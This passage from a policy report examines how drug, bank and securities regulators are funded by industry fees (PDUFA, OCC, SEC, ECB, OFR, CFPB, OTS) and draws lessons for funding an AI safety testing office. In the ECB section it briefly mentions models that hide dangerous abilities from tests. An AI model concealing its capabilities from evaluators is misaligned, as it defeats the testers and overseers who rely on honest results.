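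By the early 1990s the FDA was badly behind in reviewing new drugs. In 1992 a review took more than 29 months on average, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), and 70 per cent of new medicines won approval abroad first. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that critics complained about the wait for good drugs rather than about rejections. Congress had few ways to make the agency hurry. Cutting a slow agency's budget may make it slower, and extra money speeds up decisions only if the agency spends it on them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies would pay for more reviewers in exchange for the FDA accepting deadlines.

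### What the companies pay

A company pays once when it applies to sell a new drug, and then every year for each product it has on the market. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the current rates:

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly programme fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

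Clinical data here means results from trials that test whether the drug is safe and works. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to a limit of five per approved application. The maker of a pill sold in three strengths therefore pays about $1.25 million a year in fees. For a drug sold in five or more strengths, the maker pays about $2.1 million a year, regardless of how much the drug earns.

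Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive it for its first drug. A company whose application fails can usually resubmit it without paying again. The application fee is due on submission, so companies pay it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Approval adds a product to those charged yearly fees, but this mostly spreads the same total over more products.

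### A total that follows the work

In outline, officials set each year's total like this:

*total fees = last year's base + inflation + extra workload ± reserve adjustment*

The base for fiscal 2027 is $1,515 million, almost 6 per cent more than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The workload term lets the total rise when reviewers have more to do. The reserve adjustment keeps enough money to run the programme for 10 to 14 weeks, and ten weeks' worth is roughly $290 million. The reserve is useful because in some recent years the FDA has collected as much as $100 million less than it planned.

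By law, application fees are meant to bring in 20 per cent of the total and programme fees the other 80. Officials set each rate by dividing that share by the number of applications or products they expect. The rates can therefore fall while the base rises, as they did for 2027, when the programme fee dropped by almost 6 per cent.

The calculation does not include drug sales. If one slimming drug doubled the industry's revenue, the fees would not rise as a result unless it also brought the FDA more work. Growth in the budget depends on what the FDA and the companies agree to count as costs, and the companies bargain hard over that. At a meeting in November 2025, the companies' negotiators wanted to abolish the workload adjustment and limit the inflation adjustment to 1.5 per cent a year (FDA, 2025). If the FDA's costs had risen by 3 per cent a year, that limit would have cut what the fees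 could buy by about 7 per cent over five years. The FDA's leaders refused to discuss either idea. According to later FDA minutes, the companies accepted a compromise on workload and a smaller reserve of 10 to 12 weeks.

Drug companies' fees grew from 27 per cent of the FDA's review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 1993 to 75 per cent in 2017, according to ProPublica figures cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, put fees at over 70 per cent of the FDA's total budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025. That budget covers more than reviews, so the lower figure may not mean that the companies' share has fallen.

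### A floor under the taxpayers' share

Once companies are paying fees, Congress may be tempted to cut its own funding for the FDA. PDUFA guards against this with two conditions, known as triggers. Congress must appropriate at least a set amount to the FDA, and the FDA must spend at least a set amount of appropriated money on drug review. If either amount falls too low, the FDA can lose the right to collect the fees.

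The spending condition allows a shortfall of only 3 to 5 per cent. If the required amount were $100 million, the FDA would break the rule by spending $94 million. In the November talks it asked to widen the margin to 15 per cent, warning that failing to meet the condition would have "catastrophic impacts". The companies objected because they feared a looser rule would leave them paying an even greater share, according to December minutes from the FDA (2025).

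In April 2025 the FDA began laying off about 3,500 people. Gaffney (2025), in *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*, reported warnings from staff that the agency might breach its spending triggers and that the fee programmes could collapse within months. An agency with fewer employees spends less, so it can miss a spending minimum even when Congress has provided the money. The drug fees survived, and the FDA sent out new invoices in August 2026.

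The rule can also hurt the FDA's other work when budgets are tight, because that work has no minimum of its own. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* cites agency sources who feared that a House budget for fiscal 2026 would force the FDA to cut other work to meet its minimum for reviews.

A fee for AI testing would need some protection of this kind. If developers started paying CAISI $10 million a year in fees, Congress could withdraw its own $10 million and leave the centre's budget no bigger than before. A trigger would discourage that, but if Congress cut the appropriation anyway, a centre that depended on fees would lose those too. A gentler rule could reduce the fees as the appropriation fell instead of stopping them.

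### What the FDA promises in return

The FDA commits to deciding 90 per cent of applications within 10 months for a standard drug and six months for a "priority" drug, one that would significantly improve on existing treatments. For most new drugs, these periods now start after a 60-day check of the application, so the deadlines are 12 and eight months from submission. The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a letter listing the problems it must fix.

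No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency's power to charge fees expires every five years, and if it kept missing the deadlines, it would still have to ask the companies and Congress for a renewal. Carpenter and colleagues say the FDA risks losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

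Reviews did become much faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median today at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, and says that about 70 per cent of new medicines now win approval in the United States first. Comparing the old average with today's median exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. Today's medians also match the review deadlines, which suggests that the deadlines still determine how long reviews take.

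Much of the effect probably came from having more reviewers, whoever paid them, though the Chamber, a business lobby, gives PDUFA the credit. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. In their model, 100 extra staff in the FDA's drug centre were associated with a roughly 10 per cent higher chance that a drug still under review would win approval in a given month. Congress could have funded the same staff through an appropriation, but before 1992 it had not provided enough money to clear the backlog.

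### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines also changed the timing of the FDA's approvals. Carpenter and colleagues found that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals had shown no such peak before PDUFA.

Deadlines might lead the FDA to make hurried and therefore worse decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested this by comparing drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs from the same years. It measured the share that later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The first results were 14 per cent for the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent for the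 rest.

The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but replied that "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had problems. The finding therefore depends on eight or nine extra drugs, and a few errors in the records could change it a lot.

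A more careful 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5 per cent risk to about 15 per cent.

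Drugs that take until the deadline may be harder cases, which would make them riskier even with unlimited review time. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared them with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before PDUFA, when no deadline was approaching, and found much the same results. One possible cause, suggested by records of the FDA's expert advisory meetings, is that reviewers close to a deadline cut short the late discussions about what warnings a drug should carry and how to manage its risks.

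Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious factors that Carpenter and colleagues had left out, and after correcting for both they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the paper is partly the agency's defense of its own reviews, though few people know the agency's records better. There is much stronger evidence that approvals surge before deadlines than that the surge causes harm.

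Even if the harm is real, the benefit of faster reviews could outweigh it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the monetary value of getting drugs to market sooner and converted it into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies submitted under PDUFA and later withdrew for safety reasons. The gain includes the companies' profits, so it is not a count of lives saved. The loss leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, so the true loss could exceed 56,000 years. Still, it would have to be two and a half times that figure to cancel the smallest estimate of the gain.

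That conclusion may not carry over to AI. A slow drug review denies sick people a treatment, and a regulator can pull a bad drug from pharmacies. Delaying an AI model has downsides too, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill people who never used it. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

### Who pays and who sets the pace

These studies are evidence about deadlines, not industry money. The same fee-funded agency reviewed the drugs approved in month six and those approved in month nine, so the funding cannot explain a difference between them. Congress could attach the same deadlines to an appropriation, much as the proposal for CAISI to test every frontier model before release would.

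Drug companies' fees give them the clearest influence in the talks about what the FDA will do with the money. Every five years, officials and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" in private and send it to Congress. The industry's negotiators generally come from two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, and their member firms, according to AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII*. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, compared with three for patients, consumers and other outsiders. Many of the 57 were small working groups on a single subject, and 12 dealt with finance.

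Many of the outsiders have ties to the drug industry. Ziaks and colleagues read the minutes of 22 public meetings held during three rounds of renewal. In the latest round, 45 of 54 participants had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to drug companies. Only one health insurer or other payer attended any of the meetings, although payers cover many of the drugs. Ziaks and colleagues conclude that the meetings work mainly as listening sessions.

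Ties of this kind don't prove that the companies got their way. A patient group may work with a drug company because both want a treatment quickly. None of this shows that reviewers approve worse drugs because companies pay their salaries, either. Companies can also influence reviewers without fees. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a finding that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs later worked or consulted for the industry. Replacing fees with taxpayers' money would not by itself stop reviewers from moving to industry.

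The talks do affect what the FDA promises to do. At a meeting in April 2026, reported by the FDA (2026), outside groups worried that the new agreement's emphasis on speed might overshadow safety. They objected that the FDA would hold technical meetings with companies, but not with independent researchers, about its system for monitoring drugs already on sale. They also complained that the agreement contained no measure of whether the fees were bringing patients safer drugs sooner. Without such a measure, a regulator can meet every target in its agreement even if nobody checks whether patients are better off.

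### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's power to charge these fees expires at the end of September 2027. The FDA (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that its talks with industry were over, and published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August. Congress still has to pass a law to renew the power. In November an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to interfere, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

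The agreement keeps the current review times, with one change relevant to rushed approvals. If an inspection finds faults at a drug factory and the company asks for a meeting about them, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes several fee changes, which Congress would have to write into law. A company that runs an early-stage trial in the United States would pay half the application fee, saving $2.3 million at today's rate. Only American companies could claim the small-business waiver.

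Those two changes are unrelated to the cost of reviewing a drug. A government can use an existing fee to pursue other aims, such as bringing research back to the country. Under cost recovery, companies that don't qualify for a discount will normally pay more to make up the difference.

The agreement would also close a loophole by charging half the full application fee the first time a company extends a rare-disease drug to a common disease. At present, the company pays no fee for either the original approval or the "supplement" that extends it.

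### A fee for each AI model

Drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. AI developers give the British and American institutes their models voluntarily, so a large fee for each test would give them a reason to stop. Charging a fee for each model makes sense only where the law requires developers to submit their models.

Even then, developers would have a reason to submit fewer models. IFP estimates that running tests and tracking the technology would cost CAISI $13.7 million a year. To recover that from 20 models, CAISI would have to charge $685,000 for each. Developers might then present half of their new models as updates to old ones, much as a drug company can reach a new market through a supplement. CAISI's fee income would fall to $6.85 million, but it would have just as many new abilities to test. Doubling the fee to make up the loss would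 also double what a developer saves by calling its next model an update.

Splitting the charges into application fees and yearly fees, as PDUFA does, would soften this. If developers' yearly fees covered 80 per cent of the $13.7 million, halving the number of submissions would cost the office only $1.37 million. The office's budget would also depend less on a steady flow of new releases, which is a poor incentive for a safety office. An office funded only by a fixed fee per model would earn more by testing many models quickly, and nothing extra for spending another three weeks on a worrying one.

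A deadline would add to that pressure, because testers running out of time would be tempted to skim a model's reasoning instead of reading it all. The law could let them extend a review once if they found something serious, as the FDA may soon be able to do. It could also require the office to publish how often released models turned out to have dangerous abilities that its tests had missed. Critics of the FDA say the agency's own agreement lacks such a measure of results.

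Some of the most useful work, such as monitoring drugs after approval, has no applicant to pay for it. For PDUFA's first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on this monitoring. Congress allowed some spending on it in 2002, for a limited period after each approval, and lifted the time limit in 2007. The PDUFA agreements now also support Sentinel, the FDA's system for finding safety problems using patients' health records and insurance claims.

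Monitoring after release may matter even more for AI than for drugs, because users connect a model to new software and find ways around its safeguards that no tester tried. A fee per submission would not fund this monitoring, or the monitoring of models that a company uses only in-house and never submits. A yearly fee for each model on sale would help, but under the FDA's version, a company stops paying for a drug once it discontinues it. This is a bigger problem for AI, because patients soon stop taking a discontinued drug, while thousands of copies of a discontinued open-weight model could keep running. Charging each developer every year, as New York plans to do, would provide funding for as long as the developer met the law's thresholds.

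## Charges on banks and investment firms that pay for their supervision

Financial regulators usually charge the firms they supervise an annual fee, whether or not a firm has applied for anything. They have long experience of deciding how much more large or risky firms should pay. However, their budgets seldom grow with the industry under these fees, and one American regulator failed badly while it depended on a few large firms for its funding.

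### Bank charges that rise with size and trouble

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises banks that operate under a federal licence, or charter, instead of a state one. Twice a year it charges each bank according to its assets, which are mostly loans and securities:

*half-yearly charge = fixed amount for the size band + marginal rate × assets above the bottom of the band*

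The marginal rate applies only to the assets within the band, as in an income tax. But income tax rates usually rise with income, whereas the OCC's rates fall as banks get bigger. The schedule that the OCC (2025) set for 2026 produces these bills for banks whose assets stay the same all year:

| Bank's assets | Charge for 2026 | Per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $17,692 | $177 |
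| $1 billion | $92,040 | $92 |
| $20 billion | $1.3 million | $65 |
| $250 billion | $14.1 million | $56 |
| $2 trillion | $110.1 million | $55 |

Charging larger banks a lower rate makes sense if a bank ten times as large does not need ten times as many examiners. The same is probably true of AI developers, since testing a model takes about as much work whether it earns $1 billion or $10 billion.

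Banks in poor condition pay more. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). According to the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, a rating of 3 adds 50 per cent to the charge and a rating of 4 or 5 doubles it, but only on the first $250 billion of assets. At 2026 rates, a bank with $250 billion would pay $21.1 million a year with a rating of 3 and $28.1 million with a 4. A bank with $2 trillion would pay only 13 per cent more with a 4 than with a 1, so the surcharge is proportionally smallest for the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

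A safety office could similarly charge a developer more after serious incidents, to pay for the extra inspections. The surcharge gives the regulator a small financial reason to give firms lower ratings, and it gives firms a reason to dispute them.

The OCC's income would grow with the banks' assets if its rates were fixed, but the OCC can change them at its discretion. For 2025, the OCC (2024) raised the marginal rates on assets above $40 billion by 16 per cent and the others by 2.65 per cent. In September 2025 it cut the rates by 22 per cent on assets above $40 billion and by 30 per cent on assets below that, its fifth reduction since 2017, according to Reg Report's *OCC cuts assessment rates for national banks, federal savings associations* (2025). On 1 December 2026 it announced another cut of 25 per cent for 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National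 Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026).

The OCC said its surplus had been growing faster than its budget needs and credited the savings to efficiency. It also hopes lower charges will attract new banks to the federal system. Two months earlier, the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, had limited how many days examiners may spend at a bank (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The OCC did not connect the two decisions, but fewer days of examination should cost less. A levy does little to protect supervision from a regulator's head who wants less of it and can also lower the rate.

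### A fee on share trades that fell to zero

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, gets its budget from Congress and then collects the same amount from those markets. Stock exchanges pay a fee on the value of the shares and other securities sold on them. Each year the SEC works out the rate:

*rate = (appropriation − fees already collected) ÷ expected sales in the rest of the year*

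The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) set the fee at $20.60 per million dollars of securities sales, or about 21 cents on a sale of $10,000. The SEC needed to recover the $2,149 million that Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2026. It had collected nothing yet and expected sales of $104.1 trillion.

The rate was $27.80 until 13 May 2025. It then dropped to zero because the SEC (2025) expected to have collected its whole appropriation for the year by that date. According to the SEC (2026), the rate stayed at zero until 3 April 2026 because Congress did not pass the next appropriation until February and the law delays a new rate by 60 days.

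Average daily sales rose from $268 billion in April 2015 to $988 billion in December 2025. They passed $1.1 trillion in November 2025, the busiest month in the SEC's figures for that period, and the SEC collected nothing on those trades. If the law had fixed the rate at $27.80, the fee would have raised about $7.1 billion in the year to August 2026, more than three times the appropriation. Under the actual formula, more trading lowers the rate instead of raising more money. A rate of about $8.40 over that whole year would have covered the appropriation.

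Under this arrangement, legislators who hesitated between giving CAISI $20 million and $100 million could have chosen the larger sum at no cost to taxpayers. But they would still have to vote for the money, and a late budget would still delay it.

The SEC also collects a fee from companies that register new securities, and the law sets a revenue target for this fee that rises with inflation. The target rose from $887.8 million for fiscal 2026 to $919.1 million for 2027, and the SEC set the rate at $87.00 per million dollars to meet it, according to Mondaq. In 2023 the rate was $110.20. Indexing a budget to inflation preserves its purchasing power, but a target that grows by 3.5 per cent a year would soon be tiny compared with an industry whose sales multiply.

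### Dividing a bill by size and risk

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises banks in the euro area and charges them for the cost after each year ends. The ECB's *Total annual fees* lists a total of €690.0 million for 2025, up from €680.6 million for 2024. The ECB attributes the rise to stress tests (which check how banks would cope with a crisis), a new law on banks' computer systems, and its own spending on technology. Because the total is based on the ECB's costs, growth in the banks' assets does not directly affect it.

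The ECB first splits the bill between two groups. Large or otherwise "significant" banks, which it supervises directly, paid €659.1 million for 2025. Smaller banks, which national authorities supervise under the ECB's oversight, paid €30.9 million. Within each group, the calculation is roughly

*fee = equal share of 10% of the costs + rest of the costs × ½ × (share of assets + share of risk exposure)*

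Risk exposure is the total of a bank's assets, each weighted by how likely it is to lose money. A government bond may count as zero, while a loan to a financially weak business counts at its full value or more.

The ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* gives the figures needed to estimate a bank's fee. The ECB expects supervision of the significant banks to cost €677.0 million in 2026, and 113 of them paid fees for 2025. A tenth of the cost, split equally, is about €600,000 per bank, although banks with assets of €10 billion or less pay half of that. Together the significant banks have assets of €24,939 billion and a risk exposure of €7,900 billion. A bank with assets of €500 billion would owe about €10.6 million if its risk exposure were €100 billion, and €14.5 million if it were €200 billion.

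A bank of that size will not lend more cautiously to avoid paying an extra €3.9 million. At these rates, charging riskier banks more is a fairer way to divide the cost of supervision, because they need more attention, but it does little to discourage risk-taking.

An AI safety office would struggle to copy the risk part of the formula. Banks calculate their risk exposure under detailed international rules, and AI has no equivalent measure. The office could base part of the charge on tests of dangerous abilities, such as how well a model helps with a cyberattack. But developers would then save money if their models did badly on the tests, so the charge would reward them for models that hide their abilities, which are the models testers most need to catch. The OCC's surcharge is easier to copy because it depends on examiners' judgement of how well a firm is run.

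Because the ECB charges afterwards for what it actually spent, it also avoids the kind of surplus that built up under the Digital Services Act. A central bank can easily pay its supervisors while it waits for the fees, but a new safety office would need a loan or a reserve to cover its first year or more.

### Research that the largest financial firms pay for

The Office of Financial Research is the closest precedent in finance for publicly run AI safety research funded by a levy. Congress created it within the Treasury in 2010, after the financial crisis, to collect data and study threats to the financial system as a whole. It does not license or supervise the firms that pay for it.

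Only the largest firms pay. The Office of Financial Research's *Treasury's Assessment Program* lists bank groups with at least $250 billion in assets, smaller ones that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and other financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Twice a year, each pays

*fee = company's assets × (costs to cover ÷ all payers' assets)*

In March 2025 the costs were $56.76 million and the payers had $20.4 trillion in assets, so a company with $1 trillion owed about $2.8 million. The levy also pays for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the office advises, and for some costs of preparing for the failure of a large firm.

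The charges recover the office's costs, so the amount raised depends on what the office plans to spend. Between September 2019 and September 2023, the payers' assets grew by 8 per cent, while the half-yearly total charged almost tripled, from $24.0 million to $69.3 million. In March 2013 the office charged nothing because it still had enough money.

The charge pays for work similar to what a safety institute might do. In 2025 the office largely finished a new collection of data on repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of this lending, and the new data let them see another $5 trillion. A public AI research office could similarly collect data from across the industry on how developers use their models internally, which no single company could do.

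The American Banker opinion article *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* credits the office's researchers with warning about a risky hedge-fund trade in government bonds long before markets seized up in March 2020. The researchers later concluded that the trade had not been the biggest cause of the trouble. Their willingness to play down a danger they had pointed out is reassuring.

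The levy did not protect the office from cuts. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026, estimate | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027, estimate | $62.0 million | 72 |

In 2025 the office spent slightly more than the regular yearly budgets of AISI and CAISI combined. According to GARP (2026), its staff fell from 205 in January to 109 by the end of September, as the administration shrank the federal workforce and 30 per cent of the office's staff took offers to resign. The number of posts for 2025 does not reflect this drop. The 2026 figure includes about $23.5 million in one-off costs of cutting staff, such as severance pay, so ordinary spending had already fallen to roughly the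 2027 level.

The administration made these cuts because it wanted a smaller office. The banks had not refused to pay, and the office had $74 million at the end of fiscal 2025, though part of that had been collected early for the following year. Congress did not have to vote for the cuts, since the office needs no yearly appropriation. The levy only recovers costs, so the savings go to the banks, whose payments should fall from $94.2 million in 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027.

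A bill that Representative Bill Foster introduced in January 2026 would set minimum budgets and staff numbers for the office and let its director alone decide how to spend the money. The minimum budget would rise each year with an index of employment costs, according to congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026). The bill has made no progress since its introduction. A safety institute would need minimums for both budget and staff, because a minimum budget is of little use if officials can leave posts empty.

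### A share of another agency's expenses

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects Americans from unfair treatment by lenders and other financial firms, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than from charges on those firms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* contrasts this with other financial regulators outside the appropriations process, which generally collect fees or earn investment income. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the CFPB's funding was constitutional.

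The law sets a ceiling on what the bureau may request each year:

*ceiling = fixed share × the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation*

In 2025, Congress cut the share used to calculate the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) funding ceiling from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent. The ceiling for fiscal 2026 was therefore $466.8 million, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026), instead of about $862 million. The formula is not tied to the size of the financial industry, and Congress was able to cut the ceiling almost in half with a single vote.

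The bureau's funding then depended more on who was making the requests than on the ceiling. Each quarter the director asks for what is "reasonably necessary". The bureau received nothing in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, $145 million in the second and, if the Federal Reserve sent the full amount requested, $75.8 million in the third. In July, acting director Russell Vought requested $51.7 million for the fourth. He wrote in *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (Vought 2026) that he was asking only to comply with a court order and that the bureau could manage on a "significantly smaller budget". The four amounts add up to $272.5 million, 58 per cent of the ceiling. The bureau had received $248.9 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 alone.

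The administration had also argued that it could not lawfully request anything. By law, the money must come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In a November 2025 memo, the Justice Department took this to mean profits, so there would be nothing to transfer whenever the Federal Reserve made none. Judge Amy Berman Jackson called this "flawed reasoning", Banking Dive reported. In March 2026 a second judge ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). A third judge ruled in September that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

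In June an appeals court also stopped the administration from firing nearly two thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The same month, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's full funding and secure it (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September, House Republicans instead proposed making the bureau depend on appropriations (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*).

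A law that tied a safety office's budget to AI revenue could fail if it only capped that budget. It would have to require someone to transfer the money and the office to spend it. It should also define "revenue" precisely enough that nobody could later interpret it as "profit".

### The regulator that depended on Washington Mutual

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the standard American example of a regulator that grew too close to the firms paying for it. From 1989 to 2011 it supervised thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly make home loans, and charged them fees based mainly on their size. The largest, Washington Mutual, had $307 billion in assets when it collapsed in September 2008 in the biggest bank failure in American history.

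Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The report found that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did not force it to improve its lending. In an internal email, the agency's director, John Reich, called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent".

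The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, reached similar conclusions in their 2010 *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank*. Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had repeatedly criticised the bank's risky home loans and weak controls, but OTS relied on the bank's managers to fix the problems. It kept rating the bank 2, or fundamentally sound, until February 2008, seven months before the bank failed. When the FDIC pressed for a worse rating that summer, OTS resisted.

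A lender could also choose its regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved its bank from the OCC to OTS in March 2007. Washington Mutual could have applied to move from OTS to the OCC, and OTS would have lost its fees if it had switched. OTS charged extra for badly rated thrifts, so a worse rating would have brought in more money as long as Washington Mutual stayed. If the fees influenced OTS at all, it was more likely because OTS feared losing them altogether.

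The inquiries established that OTS had a motive for leniency, but they did not prove that the fees caused it. Many officials who had no such motive also underestimated the danger of bad mortgages. The Federal Reserve, which did not then charge banks for supervision, failed to restrain Citigroup before taxpayers had to rescue it. Congress nevertheless abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the OFR and the CFPB, and transferred most of its work to the OCC.

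### Whether fees make examiners lenient

One agency's failure is not enough evidence to separate the effect of fees from that of bad management or an unusual housing boom. The economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tried to isolate the effect of fees in a 2014 working paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, using the bands in bank regulators' fee schedules.

The fee for an extra dollar of assets changes abruptly at the edge of each band. In the OCC's 2026 schedule, for example, a bank just below $100 million in assets pays about $66 per half-year for another $1 million, while a bank just above pays about $43. Banks on either side of the threshold are otherwise much alike. If regulators' treatment of banks, or the risks banks take, also starts to vary differently with assets there, fees are a plausible cause. Economists call this comparison of slopes a regression kink design.

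Kisin and Manela found that regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid more in fees. Those banks borrowed more relative to their own capital and held riskier assets. This is better evidence than the history of OTS because it compares similar banks under the same rules. However, it covers only banks near the size thresholds between fee bands, and most of these are small because the fee schedules have few bands for very large banks. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else important changes at the same thresholds.

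A second study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, suggests that fees are only part of the explanation. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the study compares how both rated the same bank in quick succession. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state ones.

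State regulators generally charge these banks for supervision and the federal examiners did not, so the pattern is consistent with fees doing harm. But the economists linked the gap to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. A state regulator funded by taxes might therefore be lenient too, just as a national AI regulator might spare a company that its government considers vital to competing with China.

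### When only a handful of companies pay

The United States has about five frontier AI developers. If they split the cost of a $100 million safety office equally, each would provide 20 per cent of the office's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In practice the shares would be unequal, and one company could easily pay 40 per cent.

Relying on a few payers is most dangerous when one can switch to a rival regulator. If one of the five equal payers did so, an office funded by a fixed-rate levy would lose $20 million, enough to employ about 57 technical staff by IFP's estimate. Under cost recovery, the other four would each pay $25 million instead of $20 million to make up the loss, which would give them more reason to leave too. Cost recovery therefore protects a regulator only if its payers cannot switch.

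The most important safeguard is a single regulator that companies cannot avoid while they do business in its territory. New York's law comes close, since it covers any large developer whose models operate in the state, wherever the developer is headquartered. Voluntary testing does not meet this standard. Neither does Representative Obernolte's plan for private auditors, because developers could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Congress could let developers pay into a common fund and have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from that fund.

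A single regulator may still go easy on the companies it supervises, with no other agency to correct it. The FDIC was useful at Washington Mutual because it insured the deposits and wanted the bank's problems fixed. Its examiners might have helped more if OTS had not been able to obstruct them. An AI law could give a second public body the right to see the same test results and publish its disagreement, without letting companies choose between the two regulators.

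The charge should also not depend on what the office decides about a particular model, so a developer would owe the same yearly payment whether the office approved its latest model, delayed it or had nothing to approve. American drug companies' application fees meet this condition, but their yearly fees do not.

A levy on revenue can indirectly restore the link between the office's decisions and its income. Suppose the office blocks a model that would have earned $10 billion in a year. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would lose $10 million in payments from that developer. But if customers instead buy $8 billion of services from other developers that pay the same levy, the office's net loss is only $2 million. An industry-wide levy therefore gives the office less to gain from pleasing any one developer, though a rule that slowed every developer would still reduce its income.

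Cost recovery or the SEC's system would remove that last incentive, but neither lets the budget grow with the industry. A legislature could do both by setting the office's total budget as a share of worldwide AI revenue over the previous three years and dividing that amount among the developers it supervises. Several years of growth would then raise the budget, but one company's sales or one tough decision would have little effect on it.

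## Levies in gambling, nuclear power and oil, and the set share of the Human Genome Project

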